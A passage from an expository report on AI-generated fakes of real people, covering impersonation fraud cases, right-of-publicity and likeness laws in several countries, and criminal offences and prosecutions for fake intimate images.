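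The number of reports $R$ depends on three things:

$$R = V \times k \times r$$

$V$ is the number of children depicted in fakes, $k$ is the share who find out, and $r$ is the share of that group who report it. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 victims a year and half of them find out. Then 397 reports would mean that about 8% of those who found out reported it. If that share rose to 17%, reports would reach the 2026 rate without any increase in victims.

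Such a change is plausible because Report Remove has let children mark an image as fake only since 2025, and many people learned from the Grok scandal in January 2026 that such images exist and that they can complain about them. The number of victims may well have doubled too, and the reports aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. They also don't include fakes that stay on their maker's phone, and single-image tools make it easier to produce these without anyone else knowing.

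Repeating the 11-country survey with the same question would be a better test, because researchers would choose whom to ask instead of waiting for victims to come forward. The results would not rise or fall just because more or fewer victims contacted a hotline. The survey would still miss children who never learn of the images.

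## Impersonation and the laws on using a person's likeness

Impersonators also use copied faces to sell products, win a victim's trust, get past identity checks and make politicians appear to say things they never said. The evidence on these uses is more limited than the evidence on sexual images. It consists mostly of individual cases, many involving famous people, and seldom includes the number of photographs the impersonator started with.

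### Endorsements, fraud, identity cards and politics

In 2025, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact investigated social media videos in which doctors appeared to recommend food supplements. David Taylor-Robinson, a public health professor at the University of Liverpool, featured in 14 of them on TikTok. The people who made them had altered footage of him at a conference and a parliamentary hearing, rather than working from a single photograph.

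A French interior designer known publicly as Anne told the broadcaster TF1 in January 2025 that she had lost €830,000 to fraudsters posing as the actor Brad Pitt. They sent her AI-made pictures of him in a hospital bed and asked for money for his treatment. Two months later, journalists working from leaked files described a call centre in Tbilisi, Georgia, that had taken about $35 million from more than 6,000 people, partly through fake investments. Its advertising included deepfakes of British celebrities such as the consumer adviser Martin Lewis. Neither case shows that one photograph was enough to make the fakes. Fraudsters hardly need to work from one photograph when they impersonate celebrities, because anyone can find thousands of pictures of Pitt and hours of video of Lewis.

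Forged identity photographs also appear in espionage. Genians, a South Korean security company, reported in 2025 that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had used ChatGPT to make a fake South Korean military identity card for a phishing email. The case does not show that the portrait was made from a single picture of a real person. Some identity fraud doesn't require the victim's picture, since a fraudster can put his own face next to the victim's name. Copying the victim's face helps only when a person or program will compare it with a genuine photograph.

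The political example is the only one known to have been made from a single photograph. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that someone took a selfie from the profile of Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, and turned it into a video in which she seemed to speak. Stampe also mentioned Karsten Hønge, another Danish politician, whose likeness appeared in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland, but it is unclear how many photographs those posts required.

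These cases don't show that single-image personalization has changed fraud much. As with sexual fakes, the technique should matter most when the person copied has only a few pictures online, such as a relative impersonated to ask for money. Such cases rarely make the news.

### What a claimant must prove

The main American law against using someone's face without permission is the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control certain uses, usually commercial ones, of their name, face or voice. It grew out of laws like the one New York passed in 1903, which banned using people's names and pictures in advertising without their consent. The legislature was responding to a 1902 decision by the state's highest court, which rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on about 25,000 advertisements without asking her.

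The details differ from state to state. Under California's judge-made version, a claimant must prove four things:

- The defendant used her identity.
- The defendant gained some advantage from it.
- She did not consent.
- The use injured her.

California also has a statute that covers knowingly using someone's likeness on products or to advertise or sell something. The person suing must show a direct connection between the use and the commercial purpose.

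The plaintiff does not have to prove how the defendant made the picture. This helps victims of single-image personalization, which leaves no model of their likeness that they could find and present as evidence. The plaintiff must be identifiable, but no court has adopted a similarity score as the test of that. A judge or jury looks at the picture, and friends may recognise her even if a stranger would not.

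The commercial limit excludes much of the abuse described so far. A pupil who humiliates a classmate and a former partner who puts a woman's face on a fake dating profile are not selling anything. Fraudsters want money, but they are hard to identify and often live abroad, so the right is of little use against them even when it applies.

Private people also tend to recover little because courts often measure the loss by what the person could have charged. A film star can point to earlier advertising contracts, but someone who has never sold the use of her face has no such evidence and may have lost no income. California's statute therefore sets a minimum of $750, but a California appeals court refused to apply it to each use in *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008). A company had put a man's name on 14,060 certificates without permission, and he asked for $750 for each, about $10.5 million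 in total. The court allowed a single payment of $750.

Private people can sometimes prove that their likeness has commercial value. Facebook showed users' names and profile pictures to their friends in advertisements, and some users sued. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), a federal judge let the claim go ahead, reasoning that a friend's recommendation is valuable to an advertiser even if the friend isn't famous. Facebook settled for $20 million, which paid about $15 to each user who filed a claim.

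### New York and Tennessee

New York's 1903 law, still in force as amended, requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade. Because the law began as a way to protect privacy, a claimant can recover for distress as well as lost income, which makes it more useful to a private person. But she has only one year to sue.

Tennessee went further with the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security), which took effect on 1 July 2024. It added voices, including simulated ones, to the state's existing protection. It also allows claims against people who knowingly make someone's voice or likeness available to the public without authorisation, whether or not the use is in an advertisement.

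The act also covers anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. A model fine-tuned to produce a particular singer's likeness fits that description well. A general image editor probably doesn't, because people also use it to remove backgrounds and repair old photographs. The provision therefore fits the older, fine-tuned models better than the single-image tools that have since become common.

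### The NO FAKES Act

The United States has no federal right of publicity. The NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) would create something similar, which McDermott (2026), in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, describes as a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness. According to Manfredi (2026), in *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*, people could decide whether others may use their voice and likeness in AI-generated photos and videos, and could demand removal of unauthorised videos. Heirs could inherit the right, which would end no later than 70 years after the person's death.

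The version of the NO FAKES Act that senators introduced in 2025 would apply beyond advertising, so it could also help people whose likeness has no market value. Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026) quotes Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's sponsors, saying that "students and everyday Americans" need protection as well as artists. Still, the music industry has been among the bill's strongest supporters, and a private person would have to find the fake and send a notice without a record company's lawyers.

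The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026. Siler (2026), in *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*, reported in July that the bill was moving to the full Senate. That is the latest step on record, so the bill does not yet give anyone a right to sue.

### Denmark's right against realistic imitations

Denmark plans to protect everyone's face and voice through its Copyright Act. Most parties in its parliament agreed on the idea in June 2025. The government then notified a draft to the European Commission, which issued comments on 3 February 2026, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). The law missed two planned start dates, 31 March and 1 July 2026. Stampe introduced a new bill on 8 October and hopes it will take effect at the new year, but it still needed parliament's approval, according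 to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026).

The notified text, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, prohibits making a realistic digital imitation of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent. The protection covers appearance, voice and movements, applies to foreigners as well as Danes, and lasts until 50 years after the year of death. It applies even if the imitation has no commercial purpose and no harm is intended. The person who publishes the imitation must prove consent.

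An imitation is "realistic" if people could confuse it with a genuine recording or picture of the person. According to the explanatory notes, discreet fangs or elf ears might not be enough to avoid confusion, but neon green skin and pink eyes might be. An image is also usually outside the right if it comes with a clear statement that it is artificial.

That test works well for false political videos but poorly for fake nudes, because much of the harm remains even when everyone knows the picture is fake. Their victims have to rely on intimate-image offences instead. The draft also doesn't cover imitations that stay private, such as one shown at a private party.

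Breaking the new Danish rule would not be a crime, but the victim could claim compensation in a civil court. The government's main aim is to get fakes removed faster. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a person who reports illegal content to a platform has to explain why it is illegal. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, says the Danish law is meant to provide a legal basis for such reports. A victim could then cite the rule against imitations instead of arguing that a fake is defamatory or violates her privacy.

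Under Denmark's criminal code, using a person's name and picture to impersonate them or manipulate their appearance can already lead to a fine or up to six months in prison. But the manipulation has to be improper, and the victim usually has to bring the case herself. The new right would mainly help with realistic fakes that are neither advertising nor clearly criminal, such as the video of Stampe.

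### Germany and India

Germany's Art Copyright Act of 1907 generally requires consent before anyone distributes or publicly displays a picture of a recognisable person, whether or not the person is famous or the picture is used to sell something. Courts also recognise a broader right of personality, based on the constitution's protection of human dignity and personal freedom. A claimant can ask for what a reasonable licence would have cost, even if nobody negotiated one.

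In August 2025, a Berlin court used this method to award the dubbing actor Manfred Lehmann €4,000 for two YouTube videos that used an AI copy of his voice. A private person's notional fee would probably be lower, but German courts can also award money for serious violations of personality rights. In 1958, the Federal Court of Justice upheld an award of 10,000 marks to an amateur horseman whose picture had appeared on a poster for a potency tonic. He would never have licensed such an advertisement, so the court compensated him for the humiliation.

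India has no statute on the use of a person's likeness. Judges have based protection on privacy, trademark and related law, mostly in cases brought by celebrities. In September 2025, for example, the Delhi High Court ordered several websites and unnamed defendants to stop exploiting the actor Aishwarya Rai Bachchan's name and image, including through AI. Private people have weaker precedents to rely on, but in *R. Rajagopal* (1994) the Supreme Court said that using a person's name or likeness in advertising without consent can violate the right to privacy.

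People can also use data protection law against imitations. According to the notes to the Danish draft, an imitation can count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if it identifies someone. A business therefore needs a lawful basis for using a stranger's photograph to make one. India's 2023 data protection statute is much less helpful, because it exempts personal data that people have made public themselves and its main duties do not start until May 2027.

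| Law | Must the use be commercial? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's publicity statute | Yes | In force |
| New York's Civil Rights Law | Yes | In force |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Not for every claim | In force since July 2024 |
| US NO FAKES Act | No, in the 2025 version | Bill; Senate committee approved it in June 2026 |
| Denmark's right against imitations | No | Bill; introduced in October 2026 |
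| Germany's right to one's own image | No | In force |
| India's personality rights | No fixed rule; most claimants are celebrities | Court decisions, no statute |

### Parody, news and the fear of censorship

All of these systems make exceptions for news and parody, but the exceptions differ. California's statute exempts news, public affairs and sports coverage, as well as political campaigns. The state's courts also protect works that add enough creative expression to a likeness, which may be hard to show for a generated picture whose purpose is to look like the person. The ELVIS Act protects news, criticism, satire and parody to the extent that the US Constitution does, and the NO FAKES Act contains similar exceptions. Germany exempts pictures of contemporary events unless the person's own interests weigh more heavily. Indian judges have said that publicity rights do not prevent news reporting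 or satire.

Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the October bill allows satire, parody and political or social criticism unless the imitation is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. The Danish think tank Justitia objected to the same rule in the earlier draft because it was concerned that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", according to Kulturudvalget's *Spørgsmål 29*, a question from the Danish parliament's culture committee. A satirist who makes a convincing fake of a minister can't be sure in advance whether the law allows it. Stampe accepts that the line between permitted and prohibited imitations will be difficult to draw and wants the courts to decide.

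Platforms are likely to be the first to decide whether a post stays up, and they have financial reasons to be cautious. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) says that the American bill would make platforms liable for up to $750,000 per work. If a platform expects to earn $1 from a post, it loses money on average by keeping the post up whenever the chance of paying that maximum exceeds 1 in 750,000. Most awards would presumably be smaller, but a platform would still have little reason to defend a user's joke. Trendacosta's *Tell Congress* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the bill "another layer of internet censorship" and says it fails to target the real privacy harms.

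The exceptions for lawful speech and the right to challenge a removal, which supporters can cite in the laws' defense, protect people less than they seem to, because a joke about this week's news may be worthless by the time a court restores it. But if nothing could be removed without a court order, victims would have to wait instead, and their faces could spread across the internet in the meantime. Lawmakers therefore have to choose who is harmed by the delay. Penalties for false removal requests would reduce the harm to lawful speech without making genuine victims wait.

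### Selling a likeness

Giving people a property right in their likeness also makes it easier to sell. An unknown actor, for example, might sign a broad contract for her first role and later find that a studio can use her face for years. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) explains that European personality rights have traditionally been non-transferable and mainly defensive, and that Denmark's copyright-style approach departs from this. Kulturudvalget (2025) put a related criticism by the Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz to the culture minister: copyright traditionally helps people share and exploit creative work through licences and payment, whereas the Danish law is supposed to stop people from sharing imitations.

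The Danish draft partly answers this objection by requiring consent to be voluntary, specific and informed, and by letting a person withdraw it at any time. But withdrawal only affects later publication, and ordinary contract law still applies, so an actor who withdraws consent might have to compensate the studio. The draft also lets the parties transfer consent and the right to later use by agreement.

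American legislators have tried to limit contracts for the use of a person's likeness. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act would bar people from selling the rights to their likeness during their lifetime and limit adults' licences to ten years. Since 2025, California and New York have also made some vague contracts for digital replicas of performers unenforceable, particularly when the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. These limits make people less likely to sign away their likeness for life, but they don't give an unknown actor much bargaining power, because a studio can write a specific contract and refuse to hire anyone who won't sign it.

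### A shop uses a stranger's selfie

Suppose a woman who is not famous posts a selfie. Without her permission, a shop edits it to show her wearing one of its rucksacks and publishes the result as an online advertisement. The picture looks real, and her friends recognise her.

In California, she has a strong claim. The shop knowingly used her likeness to sell something, and the fact that a generator drew the rucksack and her body doesn't change that. The statute's basic award is

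$$D = \max(750,\, L) + P$$

where $L$ is her actual loss in dollars and $P$ is any profit from the advertisement that the loss doesn't already include. If a model would have charged $200 and the advertisement brought in $300 of profit, she receives $750 + $300 = $1,050. The winner can also recover legal fees from the loser, which makes a small claim more practical but also riskier. Since January 2026, she has been able to seek an urgent order that would normally require the shop to remove the picture within two business days.

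In Denmark, the advertisement would be unlawful even without the new bill. The notes to the draft cite marketing law and a 1965 Supreme Court judgment, both of which require consent for commercial use of a person's image. The new right would mainly give her a clearer basis for asking a platform to remove the advertisement, and the shop would have to prove that she had consented. The bill sets no minimum compensation, so she might still receive little.

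In Germany, publishing her recognisable picture without consent is enough to give her a claim. She can demand that the shop stop and ask for a notional licence fee, perhaps the €200 or so that a model would have charged. She could receive more if the advertisement were seriously humiliating, as the one for the potency tonic was, but a picture with a rucksack probably isn't.

Small changes to the facts have different effects under each law:

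| Facts | California's statute | Denmark's proposed right | Germany's image right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's original advertisement | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| The same advertisement with a clear "made with AI" label | Applies | Probably doesn't apply, though marketing law does | Applies |
| A stranger posts a realistic fake of her and sells nothing | Doesn't apply | Applies, unless it is mainly satire or another exception fits | Applies, unless an exception fits |

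In the last case, she has no claim under California's statute, however many people see the fake. She might still have one for defamation or invasion of privacy, but she would have to prove more than the use of her face, such as a false impression that damaged her reputation.

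## Criminal laws on making and sharing fake intimate images

Posting a fake nude of someone may be a crime even if the poster sells nothing. Most legal systems now punish people who publish such images or threaten to publish them. Laws differ on whether it is a crime to make one without showing it to anyone. This is an offence in England and South Korea, but not under US federal law if the person depicted is an adult.

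### Publishing and threatening under US federal law

The main federal offences come from the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Its criminal provisions took effect when the president signed it on 19 May 2025. By then, almost every state had criminal rules on deepfakes (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) lists seven federal offences, four for publishing and three for threatening to publish.

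To convict a man of publishing a fake of an adult woman, prosecutors must prove that:

- He knowingly published it through an online service.
- She is identifiable, and a reasonable viewer could not tell the image from a real one.
- She did not consent to its publication.
- She had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting.
- What it depicts is not a matter of public concern.
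- He intended to cause harm, or the publication did harm her psychologically, financially or in her reputation.

The maximum sentence is two years if the person depicted is an adult and three if the person is under 18. When the person is under 18, prosecutors don't have to prove lack of consent, but they must prove that the publisher wanted to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Proof of actual harm can replace proof of intent only when the victim is an adult, so a boy who posts a fake of a classmate under 18 could argue that he meant it as a joke. Images that count as child pornography or as obscene depictions of child abuse fall outside this offence, because other federal laws already punish them more severely.

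The act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law. The definition covers sexual conduct and uncovered private parts, so many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January 2026 fall outside it. Cole (2026), in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, describes a newer kind of fake on X that gives a woman more revealing clothes or a slightly different body without making her fully nude. The offence also excludes obviously crude fakes, even if they humiliate the woman shown.

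The act doesn't define "publish", so it is unclear whether sending an image to one person counts. The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could read the word as making something available to the public, which would exclude a private message to one friend. At least one federal court has taken a broader view in a case about Twitter's direct messages, but under a different law. If a court found the word ambiguous, it might have to choose the reading that favours the defendant. Many school cases could depend on this, because pupils often pass images from phone to phone.

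Under U.S. federal law, threatening to publish a fake carries up to 18 months in prison if it shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a minor. Threatening to publish a real image carries the same maximum as publishing it. The lower maximum for threats involving fakes is hard to justify from the victim's perspective, because these threats can be just as frightening. The law does not require that the image already exist. This matters because a blackmailer can now threaten someone before making the fake, which takes only one photograph.

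Senator Cory Booker held up the Take It Down Act in 2024 over its vague language and overbroad criminal penalties, then negotiated modest changes, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog.

State laws differ in what they punish. New York's law covers disseminating or publishing an intimate image, including a digitally made one, with intent to harm. Texas also makes it an offence to produce a sexual deepfake. Ohio has no law specifically on deepfakes, according to *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026), so prosecutors there rely on federal law or general offences such as harassment.

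### England's offences of sharing, creating and requesting

In England and Wales, a person "shares" an intimate image by giving or showing it to anyone, even if it never reaches the public. JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images* traces the current sharing offences to the Online Safety Act 2023. The basic offence requires only that someone shared the image without the consent of the person shown and without reasonably believing that person consented, as PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026) explains. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, or two years if the sharer wanted to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification. Threatening to share an image also carries up to two years.

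Parliament went further in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which makes it an offence to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) reports that these offences were not yet in force when the Grok scandal prompted the government to act. They took effect on 6 February 2026.

Prosecutors must prove that the defendant created the image intentionally, that the person depicted did not consent, and that the defendant did not reasonably believe she had. They don't need to prove a motive. The image must look like a photograph or film, so a drawing doesn't count. An edit also doesn't count if it shows nothing intimate that wasn't in the original photograph. The definition includes a person covered only by underwear, but it is less clear whether it includes someone in an ordinary bikini.

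The offence of requesting an image applies even if nobody makes the image, and wherever the person receiving the request is. Someone who types an instruction into a private generator presumably creates the image himself. If he posts the instruction publicly, as Grok's users did, he may also be requesting the image, because the offence covers requests made available to people generally.

The time limit matters because victims may find a private image long after someone made it. In England, prosecutors normally have six months from the date of a minor offence to bring a case. For creating or requesting a fake intimate image, they have six months from when they learn of sufficient evidence, up to three years after the offence. If a man makes a fake of his girlfriend on 1 March 2026, she finds it in December, and a prosecutor has enough evidence on 1 January 2027, the prosecutor has until the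 end of June 2027. The ordinary limit would have expired around the end of August 2026, before she found the image.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* would extend the longer limit to the basic sharing offence, but the government had not yet brought that part into force when the amended text was published in July 2026. Another part, already in force, makes it an offence to supply tools for making fake intimate images.

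### The EU, South Korea and Australia

EU Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, sets a minimum that national laws must meet by 14 June 2027. Member states must punish people who make or alter sexual images of someone without consent and then make them accessible to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. According to the directive's preamble, images are "accessible to the public" if they could reach a number of people. The directive therefore doesn't require a country to punish someone who keeps a fake without sharing it, and probably not someone who sends it to one friend.

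The directive has another gap that affects nudification. Its rule on altered material refers to images that make a person appear to engage in "sexually explicit activities", which may not include a fake of a woman standing naked. Countries can go further, as France already does with its 2024 offence, which covers sexual deepfakes shown to the public or to a third party. Denmark is not bound by the directive because it has an opt-out from EU criminal law.

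South Korea punishes the widest range of conduct. Its 2020 law covered making a sexual deepfake only if the maker intended to distribute it. After the Telegram scandal of 2024, parliament removed that condition and raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing sexual deepfakes to seven years. It also made possessing, buying, storing or viewing them punishable by up to three years. Blackmailing someone with a deepfake carries at least one year, and using it to force them to do something carries at least three.

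Australia's federal offence covers people who transmit sexual material through a phone or internet service, including by posting it, when they know the adult depicted does not consent or are reckless about it. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the sender also made or altered the material. Making the image is not a federal offence on its own, but some states criminalise it. Victoria has an offence of producing an intimate image, and New South Wales passed a law against creating sexual deepfakes in 2025.

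The table covers fakes of adults:

| Law | Act covered | Mental element | Private creation | Maximum prison term | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publishing online | Knowing publication, with intent to harm or actual harm | Not an offence | 2 years | May 2025 |
| New York | Disseminating or publishing | Intent to harm | Not an offence | 1 year | 2023, for deepfakes |
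| Texas | Producing or distributing | Knowledge | Production is an offence | 1 year, for a first offence | September 2023 |
| England and Wales, sharing | Giving, showing or making available to anyone | No reasonable belief in consent | Covered separately | 6 months; 2 years with an aggravating motive | January 2024 |
| England and Wales, creating | Creating or requesting | No reasonable belief in consent | Offence | 6 months | February 2026 |
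| EU Directive 2024/1385 | Making accessible to the public | Intentional conduct likely to cause serious harm | Not required | Countries must set a maximum of at least 1 year | National laws due June 2027 |
| South Korea | Making, distributing, possessing or viewing | Intentional conduct | Offence | 7 years; 3 for possessing or viewing | October 2024 |
| Australia, federal | Transmitting | Knowledge of or recklessness about lack of consent | Not an offence on its own | 6 years; 7 for the maker | September 2024 |

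Maximum sentences are a poor guide to what offenders actually receive, but how they rank across jurisdictions is still surprising. Someone who makes one fake and deletes it could in theory get seven years in South Korea, while posting a hundred for strangers to see is a misdemeanour under New York state law.

The rules for images of children are much stricter almost everywhere. In September 2026, a federal judge sentenced a man to five years in prison after police found digitally altered abuse images on his phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026). Possessing the images would not have been a federal crime if they had shown adults.

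### Why creation matters more when it takes seconds

Laws against publication made sense when most people who made deepfakes did so to post them on websites, where police could find them. With a single-image tool, someone can make a fake of a colleague out of curiosity, look at it and never share it.

Most of the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin logged with their decoy editors were to undress or sexualise the person pictured. If the editors had worked, obtaining the images would not by itself have broken a law against publishing them, though some users might have posted them later.

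A ban on possessing fake intimate images applies only to people who keep them. Users who can remake an image in ten seconds have little reason to store it. They need only the original photograph, which is legal to keep and may be on the victim's public profile. A ban on creating the images covers these users even if they delete the fake immediately, though proving the offence may then depend on a company's records.

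Creation is also the last stage at which the law can act before the image spreads beyond the victim's control. After someone shares a fake in a group chat, a prosecution can punish the sender, but classmates will already have seen it. In the United States, platforms must remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours, but a whole class may have seen it by then.

### Should private creation be a crime?

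In 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended against making it an offence to create a fake intimate image without sharing it. Ministers later proposed such an offence, but it would have required proof of a bad motive. Campaigners, including the Conservative peer Charlotte Owen, argued that lack of consent should be enough, and the 2025 act adopted that test.

Supporters of that test argue that sexual autonomy entitles a woman to decide whether anyone makes a realistic sexual picture of her, just as she decides whether anyone photographs her undressed. Her objection doesn't depend on what the man plans to do with the picture. Requiring a motive would also give him an easy defence, since he could claim he was only testing the software.

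Opponents of criminalizing private creation argue that people are free to imagine others sexually without permission, and that a picture nobody else sees does no more harm than a thought. The comparison is weak because a flatmate can find the file, a hacker can steal it, or its maker can post it after an argument. Laws already punish some risky acts before they cause harm, such as drunk driving. But the risk of a leak is a weaker argument when the maker deletes the image immediately, so supporters then have to rely on autonomy alone.

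Free expression is a harder obstacle in the United States. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals panel ruled that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse material at home if it depicts no real child. The ruling rested on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court protected private possession of obscene material. A defendant charged with privately making a fake of an adult would probably cite *Stanley* too.

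Prosecutors would have a good answer, because a real person appears in the fake. The appeals ruling did not extend to images of real children, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court distinguished images of wholly invented children from altered pictures of real ones. Neither decision settles whether the state may punish an adult for a private fake of another adult. An offence limited to realistic images of identifiable people would be more likely to be upheld than a broad ban on sexual pictures made with AI.

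England protects expression differently. Its law covers only images that look like photographs, and a defendant can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse. An investigator testing whether a tool produces fake nudes might have such an excuse. But the act doesn't list acceptable excuses, so someone with a good reason can't be sure in advance that a court will accept it. Ministers must publish a review of this defence by February 2028.

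Making a private fake is also hard to prove because police will usually discover the image only if someone sees it on a device or officers seize a phone for another reason. Anyone who sees a published fake, by contrast, can report it. Suppose, for illustration, that one private fake in 50 comes to light and police can prove who made half of those. Then 99 makers in 100 would face no legal consequences. Heavier sentences would do little to deter a curious teenager who doesn't expect anyone to find out.

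The offence of making fake intimate images deters fewer people when detection is low, but some will still stop because the act is illegal, just as many people obey laws that police rarely enforce. A victim who finds the images can go to the police before the maker publishes them. English courts can also treat the phone or computer containing the image as property used for the crime and take it from the offender.

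The objection about teenagers is the most practical one. Most of the people arrested in South Korea's 2024 scandal were teenagers, and a criminal record can affect a 15-year-old long after he has understood what he did. But legalising the private creation of fake images of adults would not protect most boys like these. England's new offence applies only to images that appear to show an adult. A boy who makes an indecent fake of a 14-year-old classmate comes under the older law on child abuse images, which covers realistic fakes and carries up to ten years in prison.

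Lawmakers can allow lighter treatment for teenagers without making it legal to create fake intimate images. Police in England and Wales can record that a pupil committed an offence and decide that further action would not be in the public interest. Korean courts can send offenders under 19 to juvenile measures such as counselling and supervision, and children under 14 cannot receive a criminal sentence. Because creating the image is still an offence, the victim has a recognised complaint and the school has a reason to act. But officers and prosecutors make these choices case by case, so two teenagers who did the same thing may be treated very differently.

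A consent-based offence with a low maximum sentence, as in England, is easier to defend than South Korea's maximum of seven years for making an image nobody else has seen. It lets police intervene early and leaves heavier sentences for people who use the images to threaten someone, distribute them or profit from them.

### Suing the person responsible

A civil claim gives the victim more control, because she doesn't need a prosecutor to take the case. She also only has to prove her case on the balance of probabilities. But she must know who made or shared the fake, pay a lawyer and hope that the defendant has money, which a classmate often doesn't have.

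The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't give victims a right to sue. A 2022 federal law lets people sue when someone discloses intimate images of them without consent, and those who win can claim $150,000 without proving their losses. The Congressional Research Service says it is unsettled whether that law covers deepfakes. Its definition of an intimate image might be broad enough, but Congress used a separate term, "digital forgery", in the 2025 act and left the 2022 law unchanged, so a court could conclude that the older law covers only real images.

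The DEFIANCE Act would create a federal claim for victims of sexual deepfakes. As introduced in the Senate, the bill would allow $150,000 in damages, or $250,000 if the fake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. It would cover people who disclose a fake, and people who make or possess one with intent to disclose it, so someone who meant only to look at it himself would probably not be liable. Leodex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law* reports that the Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in January 2026. The House of Representatives still had to approve it.

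For now, American victims mostly have to use state law. California, for example, lets a person sue someone who discloses a sexual deepfake of her without consent and recover at least $1,500 in damages, even if she can't prove a loss.

In Australia, a regulator can bring the case instead of the victim. The eSafety Commissioner sued Anthony Rotondo for posting deepfakes of prominent women, and in September 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay A$343,500. This spared the women the cost of suing, but the penalty went to the government rather than to them.

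### The first convictions

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes* describes his campaign against at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone. He sent one victim's co-workers fake videos of her having sex with her father. He also demanded nude photos from victims' mothers, threatening to circulate images of their daughters if they refused, and put the faces of boys from his community into sexual videos.

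On 8 September, a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years. News reports correctly called it the first sentence under the act, but most of the 15 years is probably for his other crimes. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, and one count of publishing a fake carries at most two years for an adult victim and three for a minor. Prosecutors also could not apply the act to anything he had published before 19 May 2025, only a few weeks before the harassment ended.

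The case therefore doesn't show what happens to someone who posts a single fake and does nothing else. More relevant cases may follow. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors in Brooklyn have announced two arrests under the act.

When the victims are children, prosecutors can use older laws with heavier penalties. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison* describes another Ohio man, who admitted distributing real abuse images and using AI to turn pictures of children he had access to into abuse material. The court sentenced him for two child pornography crimes, without relying on the 2025 act.

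### Seizing the websites

In June 2026, US authorities seized two domains belonging to a site that published fake sexual images of famous women. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* calls it the first seizure of a domain for violating the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A federal judge issued the warrant after finding probable cause to believe that people were using the domains to commit crimes under the act. Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the seizure did not require a conviction.

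The affidavit shows how investigators addressed the act's harm requirement. According to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026), they interviewed a victim who said the images were forged, she had not consented, and they had caused her psychological harm. The site's operators had asked any upset celebrity why she felt disadvantaged when almost every other famous woman was on the site too.

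Officials have described the site as holding anywhere from thousands to hundreds of thousands of images and videos. The most detailed count, from French investigators, is about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, or roughly 22 items per person. The site had 200,000 user accounts.

Italian police had told the Americans about the site, and French police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice, accusing him of being an administrator. He was arrested on French charges, not under the American act. The Council of Europe's *United States, Italy and France* explains that the countries shared evidence under the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that provides for preserving, producing and seizing digital evidence. Such cooperation is essential when the victims, the operator and the website's address are in different countries.

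A second group of seizures relied on New York state law. On 14 September 2026, the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced that his office had seized 12 domains under a court order. *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (Ali, 2026) reports that the sites sold fake sexual videos of about 1,200 people, mostly women in public life. The office relied on New York's offence of unlawfully disseminating or publishing an intimate image, a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in jail, according to *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026).

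The investigation began with one woman's complaint, and prosecutors had not charged anyone when they announced the seizures. Bragg said his office could act against any site that posts a person's image without consent if people can open the site in Manhattan. That lets local prosecutors pursue websites run from far outside the city, but they may still need another country's help to arrest the people who run them.

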